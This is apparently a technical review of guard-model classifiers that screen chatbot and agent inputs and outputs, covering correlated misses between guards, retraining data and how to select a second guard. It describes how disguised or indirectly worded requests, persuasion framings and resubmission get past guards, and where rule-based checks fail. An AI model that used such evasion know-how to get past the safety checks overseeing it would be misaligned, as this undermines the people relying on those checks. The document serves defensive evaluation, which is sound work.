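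*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) warns developers not to mistake a stronger layer of defence for an additional one. Further safety training may reduce the gaps in an existing layer, but it doesn't add another. A second guard model trained on much the same data as the first may add some protection, but less than an independent layer would.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, offers a way to measure this effect. The study tested five checks on the actions of AI agents, which can run commands or change files. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of a proposed action. The other four were chatbots acting as judges. Of 1,119 proposed actions, 560 were dangerous enough to block.

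Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge, yet only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those judges, almost exactly what independent errors would produce.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers,

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*,

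where *P* is the joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, *n* is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. The table gives the results for all pairs, counting an action as missed if a check referred it to a human instead of blocking it.

| Pair | Median φ | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 0.43 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Rules and one judge | 0.01 | 1.9 to 2.1 |

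Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. Yang added a judge from a third company, and its φ with the other four was between 0.40 and 0.50. We can't tell from the study how much of this correlation comes from shared training data. Difficult cases account for between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on the calculation.

A check's own accuracy was also a poor predictor of its value to the stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the judges could already catch every additional dangerous action that those rules caught. The same may happen when a developer improves a second guard model with examples that the first already handles well.

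These results don't prove that rules and judges are independent. On unfamiliar cases, mostly about cloud systems and software infrastructure, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions. On another team's test set, where every check missed most cases, the pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang didn't test an attacker who adapts to the checks, and someone who knows the rules could write an action that none of them matches. The judges were general chatbots, so pairs of guard models might behave differently.

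### Controls that fail for other reasons

A control that doesn't depend on recognising harmful language is more likely to catch what a guard model misses. The table compares several controls that a developer might add to an input guard.

| Added control | What could still get past both |
|---|---|
| A second guard model trained on similar data | Requests with a subject, wording or misleading cue that both models handle badly |
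| An output guard | Requests whose replies are also well disguised |
| Fixed rules | Requests that the rules don't cover |
| Human review of flagged prompts | Anything that the guard model doesn't flag |
| Account limits | Requests that succeed within the permitted number of attempts |
| Restricted tools | Harm that needs no tool, such as dangerous instructions |

Ghanem argues that a human reviewer who sees the machine's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer independent of it. Having reviewers check a random sample of unflagged prompts without seeing the verdict would avoid that problem and could reveal misses, but they can check only a limited number of prompts.

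Researchers also have to decide how to score referrals to a human. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if reviewers stop all 47 and 9.8% if they stop none. Switching between these two assumptions reversed five of the study's conclusions, including the one about whether that judge was unusually accurate.

Account limits can work even when every classifier misses the same request, if they don't rely on the classifiers' flags. If an application suspends an account after ten flagged prompts, a user who stays inside the shared blind spot will never reach the limit. A cap on total prompts would still apply. It would hinder an attack that needs hundreds of attempts more than one that needs a couple of dozen, and it wouldn't stop a request that succeeds the first time.

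Restricting an AI agent's tools limits the damage when guard models miss a harmful request. If the agent has no permission to delete a customer database, a disguised request to delete it will fail even if every guard model passes it. The restriction can also fail, for example if someone sets the permissions wrongly, but that failure doesn't depend on how the request is worded. Eslamimehr's design also lets monitoring systems disable tools or restore an earlier approved version of the model after a problem appears.

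Developers can try to limit the harmful information that the target model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models pretrained on filtered data. Adding circuit-breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content, made these models more resistant to some attacks than filtering alone did.

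## Which kinds of data diversity might help

Training data can be diverse within a set, when one guard model learns from a wide range of examples, or between sets, when two guard models learn from different examples. The argument's fifth premise, that different training data would make misses coincide less often, is about diversity between sets, but nearly all the published experiments are about diversity within a set.

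### Adding the same data to every model

In this invented example, two guard models check 1,000 harmful prompts, of which 50 use financial jargon and 50 use coded slang. Neither model has learned from prompts like these, so both miss all 100. Each also misses 90 of the other 900 prompts, independently of the other model, so they share nine of those misses. The table shows what happens if new training data fixes the gap it covers and changes nothing else.

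| New training data | Missed by each model | Missed by both | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 109 | 0.47 |
| Finance for both models | 140 | 59 | 0.33 |
| Finance for one model, slang for the other | 140 | 9 | −0.09 |
| Finance and slang for both models | 90 | 9 | 0.01 |

If both developers add the same financial dataset, each model's recall rises from 81% to 86%, but 59 prompts still get past both models, and 50 of those are in slang. If one developer adds the financial dataset and the other adds a slang dataset, each model's recall is also 86%, but only nine prompts get past both. A buyer who compared published recall would see no difference between the two cases.

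Adding both datasets to both models works best, since only nine prompts get past both and each model also improves individually. So once someone finds a gap, every developer should fill it. Different training sets help with gaps that nobody has found yet, because developers who collect data independently are less likely to overlook the same thing.

### Several wordings of one request

After finding that indirectly worded requests got past guard models, Karne tried to fix the problem by retraining Qwen3Guard 8B. Karne trained on 450 of the 647 harmful requests and tested on the other 197, keeping all the wordings of a request in the same set. Karne trained each version three times with different random seeds and set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

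The table compares the versions. The second column covers 105 test requests that Gemma, the target model, answers when they are worded indirectly. The last column shows average recall on 24 outside test sets.

| Training data | Recall on answered requests | False alarms, indirect harmless prompts | False alarms, harmless prompts with harm-related words | Recall on outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
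| No retraining | 24% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | Under 1% | 14% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16% | 11% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts, both in three wordings | 89% | 1% | 9% | 55% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench prompts | 91% | 2% | 8% | 44% |

Training on three wordings of each harmful request raised recall from 24% to 98%, but the guard also began to flag 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. Every rewritten prompt in its training data was harmful, so it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Karne then replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with 450 that also came in three wordings. False alarms on indirect prompts fell to 1%, and recall was still 89%.

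The 89% is also more trustworthy than the 98%. Claude Opus 5 wrote most of the harmful rewrites for both training and testing, so a guard could have scored well partly by recognising Claude's style. When the harmless examples include rewrites made with the same instructions, style is a much weaker clue to the label.

Hard negatives, which are harmless examples written to look harmful, are meant to reduce false alarms, but they can also make a guard miss more harmful requests. When Karne added 1,350 of them from OR-Bench to the training data, average recall on the outside tests fell back to 44%, its level before any retraining. Recall on requests that use persuasion, such as an appeal to expert authority, fell from 36% to 4%. OR-Bench prompts and many persuasion attacks are both indirect and close to harmful subjects, so the guard apparently learned to treat that way of writing as safe.

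If several developers add the same public hard negatives to reduce false alarms, their models could develop a new shared blind spot. GSPR's training data already includes OR-Bench, although GSPR's other training examples may weaken the effect.

Karne got better results after adding 450 harmless prompts that contained harm-related words and came in all three wordings. This version also penalized changes to the original guard's scores on harmless text. False alarms on prompts with such words fell from 9% to 5%, and recall on the answered requests stayed at 88%, but recall on persuasion requests dropped from 36% to 23%.

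The improvement on outside tests is less impressive than it looks. With a looser threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, the original Qwen3Guard caught 62% of the harmful prompts in those tests, compared with 55% for the version trained on both kinds of rewrite. Both then flagged roughly 8% to 9% of harmless prompts containing harm-related words. Also, 21 of the 24 outside tests are variants of one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, so the average draws on few independent sources. Retraining was still clearly better on the softened requests, where the original guard caught only 62% even at the looser threshold.

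The same recipe raised Llama Guard 3's recall on the answered requests from 5% to about 90%. In a separate test on 88 requests that Gemma refuses when they are blunt but answers in softer wording, the retrained Qwen3Guard missed about five and the retrained Llama Guard 3 about four. Karne measured joint misses only for the original models, so the two retrained models could have missed nearly the same requests or entirely different ones. With so few misses, it would take a much larger test to determine how much they overlap.

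### Finance, medicine and law

ExpGuard fills a gap in subject matter. Choi and colleagues collected technical terms from Wikipedia, removed people, organisations and countries, and used GPT-4o to discard terms with little potential for harm. Three people then reviewed the rest, leaving 989 terms for finance, 1,012 for healthcare and 645 for law. GPT-4o wrote harmful prompts around each term, in short and long versions, using the term's Wikipedia summary as background.

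These specialised examples make up 19,907 of the 56,653 in the training set. On a test set of 2,275 examples labelled by experts in the three fields, ExpGuard outperformed WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on replies. It also remained competitive on eight public benchmarks, so the specialised data don't seem to have made it worse at classifying general requests.

However, the test examples came from the same pipeline as the training data. The results on them show that ExpGuard can handle new prompts of a familiar kind, but real fraudsters may write differently from GPT-4o. Some of the labels also depend on a strict policy. One example in the dataset is a request for instructions on arbitrage betting, which means placing bets with several bookmakers so that the odds guarantee a profit. Choi and colleagues label this as harmful, though they acknowledge in their explanation that it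 isn't always illegal. Another guard model might pass the request because its policy allows arbitrage betting.

The comparison with WildGuard measures accuracy but doesn't show how many of WildGuard's misses ExpGuard catches, which a buyer who already runs WildGuard would need to know. ExpGuard seems a promising second classifier for a bank or a hospital, because its new data cover subjects that general datasets largely lack. But much of its other data come from HH-RLHF, Aegis 2.0 and the chat logs, so it may share more of WildGuard's misses on everyday requests.

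### More languages

Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues published PolyGuard, a family of guard models for 17 languages, in 2025. It is unrelated to POLY-GUARD, a benchmark of policies from different domains. *HaloGuard 2.0* lists an F1 of 87.1 for the 7-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard on the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts, PolyGuard's multilingual test set, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3.

PolyGuardPrompts combines human-checked machine translations of WildGuardMix with natural conversations in several languages. A translated dataset teaches a guard to recognise requests in more languages, but it doesn't cover new kinds of harm. If two developers translate the same English prompts, a subject missing from the English will be missing from every translation.

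PolyGuard's training set, PolyGuardMix, is now one of the shared public datasets. *HaloGuard 2.0* used 1,055,192 of its conversations to train a small multilingual output guard. After training on these alone, the guard had an F1 of 64.9 on the replies in PolyGuardPrompts. With added examples aimed at the guard's mistakes, its F1 rose to 83.1, five points above the best earlier model tested on the same labels. But those were mistakes on PolyGuardPrompts itself, so the final score probably overstates how well the guard would do on an unfamiliar test.

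Results also vary between languages. The finished guard missed 4.6% of harmful replies in English but 22.2% in Hindi, so an average over 17 languages can hide a serious weakness in one.

Translating only harmful examples can teach a guard to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. This happened with an early version of the input guard in *HaloGuard 1.0*, which even flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The team then translated harmful prompts together with closely matched harmless ones, covering 46 languages. This reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The released 0.8-billion-parameter model still flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English.

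These multilingual results measure only accuracy. One of the HaloGuard models was trained on PolyGuard's data, but the results don't show whether PolyGuard and the HaloGuard models miss the same requests.

### Prompts written from a policy

*HaloGuard 1.0* starts with a written policy and uses it to decide which examples to generate, whereas most developers collect examples first and label them afterwards. The policy has 46 parts, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on ordinary ones, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Counting the examples in each subcategory reveals some gaps before training, and developers can fill them by generating more examples.

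For every harmful subcategory, the policy also describes the legitimate requests that most resemble it. Requests for help with arson, for example, have counterparts about fire investigation that use words such as "accelerant". The team generated pairs of prompts that shared a subject and much of their vocabulary but differed in purpose. It also applied the same disguises, such as role-play, to harmful and harmless prompts, so that neither the words nor the disguise would predict the label.

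The smaller model averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks, while the best of the other open guards compared averaged 87.0. The paper attributes the result to its paired examples but doesn't test a version trained without them, so other features of the 1.26 million examples could also be responsible.

The data depend more on the public pool than the method suggests. To make its prompts sound realistic, the team drew on 49,550 examples from WildGuard, more than 32,000 from the two Aegis datasets and about 5,000 from ToxicChat. Four of the seven benchmarks come from the same collections. The team used only the training splits, but a guard can still benefit from having seen a collection's style. Organising the data by a written policy isn't enough reason for a buyer to assume that this guard's errors will differ from WildGuard's.

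### Safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt

The first training set for the output guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* had a different flaw. Of its 144,721 unsafe replies, 98% were harmful from the first token, so the guard could often predict the right label from the prompt alone.

One test of a guard model used 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one became harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. It gave both replies the same verdict in about 86% of pairs, which is good evidence that its verdict depended mainly on the prompt.

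In an initial attempt to reduce false alarms, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe but added no matching unsafe replies. The guard's false-positive rate halved, but its recall for harmful content fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because it began to classify whole subjects as safe. It had learned a new shortcut from difficult examples added under only one label, as with the OR-Bench prompts.

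In another early attempt, the team added matched pairs but used different language models to write the safe and unsafe replies. The guard then classified 88% of the test pairs correctly, but its average F1 on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The team attributes part of this difference to writing style, which could have revealed the label in the pairs but not in the benchmarks.

For the final version, one language model wrote both replies in each pair. The new set contained 106,043 replies, and about half of the unsafe ones opened with harmless text, such as a refusal or a warning. The team trained a copy of the original guard on these replies, then averaged the two models' weights. Average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6. The false-positive rate fell from 23.0% to 14.3%, and the miss rate from 30.2% to 19.5%.

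The team chose which mistakes to correct partly by studying the guard's errors on those same six benchmarks, so the gain on unfamiliar data may be smaller. On WildGuard's test set, the miss rate rose from 28.7% to 30.1%, although false alarms fell sharply.

In an earlier round of this experiment, the copy trained only on the new pairs had an average F1 of 69.1, and a model trained from scratch on the old and new data together had 70.7. Both were worse than the original guard, but averaging the original with a separately trained copy produced a much better model. The team attributes this to the two models making different errors. If so, a model that is weaker overall can still help when its training data differ. But the team reports no joint miss rate, and an averaged model isn't the same as two models that each check the text.

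The team also recommends using its input and output guards together, although it has not yet evaluated the combination. Both guards follow the same written policy, so both could miss a harm that the policy leaves out.

### Policies supplied at run time

Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard model from Mistral, takes the deployer's own policy as input, as does OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. This should reduce shared misses that arise when two developers leave the same harm out of their policies.

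Even when a policy forbids fraud, the guard still has to recognise a disguised request for it. Karne ran gpt-oss-safeguard with one policy based on Llama Guard's categories and another based on WildGuard's. Of 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 with the first policy and 172 with the second. Part of that small difference may be noise, because the guard's verdicts vary between runs. With both policies, it flagged more requests when the wording was blunter.

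Karne's is also the only one of these studies to measure error overlap for a guard of this kind. Of the seven monitors, gpt-oss-safeguard had the most independent errors, but its run-time policy may not be the reason. Its verdicts are unstable, which could also make its errors look more independent. Because of this instability, a user whose request is blocked might get it through by sending it again.

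*HaloGuard 2.0* collects figures for Shieldstral from Mistral's report, but they cover only accuracy. Shieldstral's average F1 was 82.5 on the six English benchmarks for replies, slightly better than 80.9 for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. Mistral trained Shieldstral on 54.1 million examples, over 40 times as many as the Qwen team used for Qwen3Guard. A set that large could cover many more kinds of request, but its size doesn't show how much it overlaps with other guards' training data.

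Run-time policies make it easier for a deployer to give two such guards the same policy and compare their misses. Differences in the guards' original definitions of harm then matter less, so any misses they still share are more likely to come from difficult requests or similar training. If the deployer's policy leaves out a harm, though, both guards may allow it.

### Objections to relying on new data

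Synthetic examples from one language model have that model's habits and lack whatever it refuses to write. Karne had to drop 29 of the original 714 requests, mostly about biology, because the language model wouldn't reword them. Other developers who used the same model would probably have a similar gap. Having one model write both safe and unsafe examples stops its style from revealing the label, but developers still need other models or human specialists to cover the missing subjects. *HaloGuard 2.0* used several generators for its first training set, including some with reduced safety training that would write harmful replies.

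Combining datasets can also create contradictory labels, because each dataset defines harm in its own way. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed 1,420 cases in which its guard disagreed with a benchmark. Applying its own policy, it attributed 77% of the apparent misses in this review to labelling errors, but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. One prompt labelled harmful was "Tell me a joke about men". Correcting such labels reduced the smaller model's reported miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

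Developers can deal with conflicting labels by relabelling everything under one policy, as the Llama Guard and Granite Guardian teams did with Anthropic's prompts, or by removing doubtful examples. Choi and colleagues kept an example only if at least two of three language models from different companies put it in the same category, which removed 4.8% of the specialised examples they had generated. But a team benefits from correcting a benchmark in its own guard's favour, so people outside the team should do the relabelling, without seeing the guard's verdict.

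Outsiders can't check how much two private training sets overlap. A developer could claim that its data are new even if much of the set is rewritten public prompts. Buyers can still measure whether two models miss the same requests, which matters more to them than where the examples came from. Developers could also compare digital fingerprints of their examples without revealing the text, but this would find only exact copies, not translations or rewrites.

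Finally, any dataset that improves one guard model may soon be in the training data of many others. Karne has released the rewritten requests, and Choi and colleagues have released ExpGuard's data. As the invented example showed, training on shared data still helps users if the data fill a real gap, but it removes the difference between models. One way to keep the models different is to share the method and let each organisation apply it to different material. Karne suggests that deployers rewrite harmful and harmless requests from their own traffic at several levels of directness.

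### Choosing a second guard model

A deployer who trains a guard should test it on whole datasets left out of training, as Fomin did with his probes, and should also leave out close relatives of those datasets. Someone who tests on PolyGuardPrompts, for example, should remove WildGuardMix from the training data, because many of the test prompts are translated from it. The same applies to rewritten prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* keeps each request together with its harmless counterpart, disguised versions and translations, so that a guard is never tested on a variant of a training prompt.

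A deployer who downloads a guard model can't choose its training data. The best substitute is to test the model on a private set of new requests, either written after the model's release or taken from the deployer's own logs. People should label these requests under the deployer's policy. The set should include indirect and blunt versions of the same request, and harmless prompts on the same subjects. It has to stay private because otherwise it may end up in the next model's training data.

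It also helps to send every harmful prompt to the target model several times, as Karne did, and record which ones it answers, because those are the prompts that matter most for a classifier to catch.

The deployer should set thresholds on ordinary traffic from the application. In Karne's study, thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat prompts flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts, although both collections contain real chatbot conversations.

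In another invented example, a deployer is choosing among the options in the table. The guard it already runs misses 200 of 1,000 harmful prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones. The deployer will let the total false-positive rate rise to 2%, which is the rate for every option in the table.

| Option | New model's recall on all 1,000 prompts | First model's 200 misses now caught | Prompts still missed |
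|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the first model's threshold | No new model | 60 | 140 |
| Add model B | 82% | 40 | 160 |
| Add model C | 70% | 90 | 110 |

Model B has better recall than model C but catches fewer of the prompts that the first model misses. Even lowering the first model's threshold, which needs no second model, would be better than adding model B. Model C is the best option, although a buyer who looked only at benchmark scores would probably reject it.

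The deployer should choose the model and its threshold on one half of the private test set and check the result on the other half, so that a lucky choice doesn't look like an improvement. Variants of the same request should stay in the same half. Comparing the models on each kind of harm separately also helps.

If two candidates for the second guard perform about equally well in tests, the one whose training prompts, labels and base model differ more from the first guard's is probably the safer choice. No test set contains every kind of harmful request, and a model with more of these differences is less likely to share the first guard's undiscovered gaps. The deployer should repeat the comparison whenever either model is updated, since the new version may have been trained on the same public dataset as the other guard.
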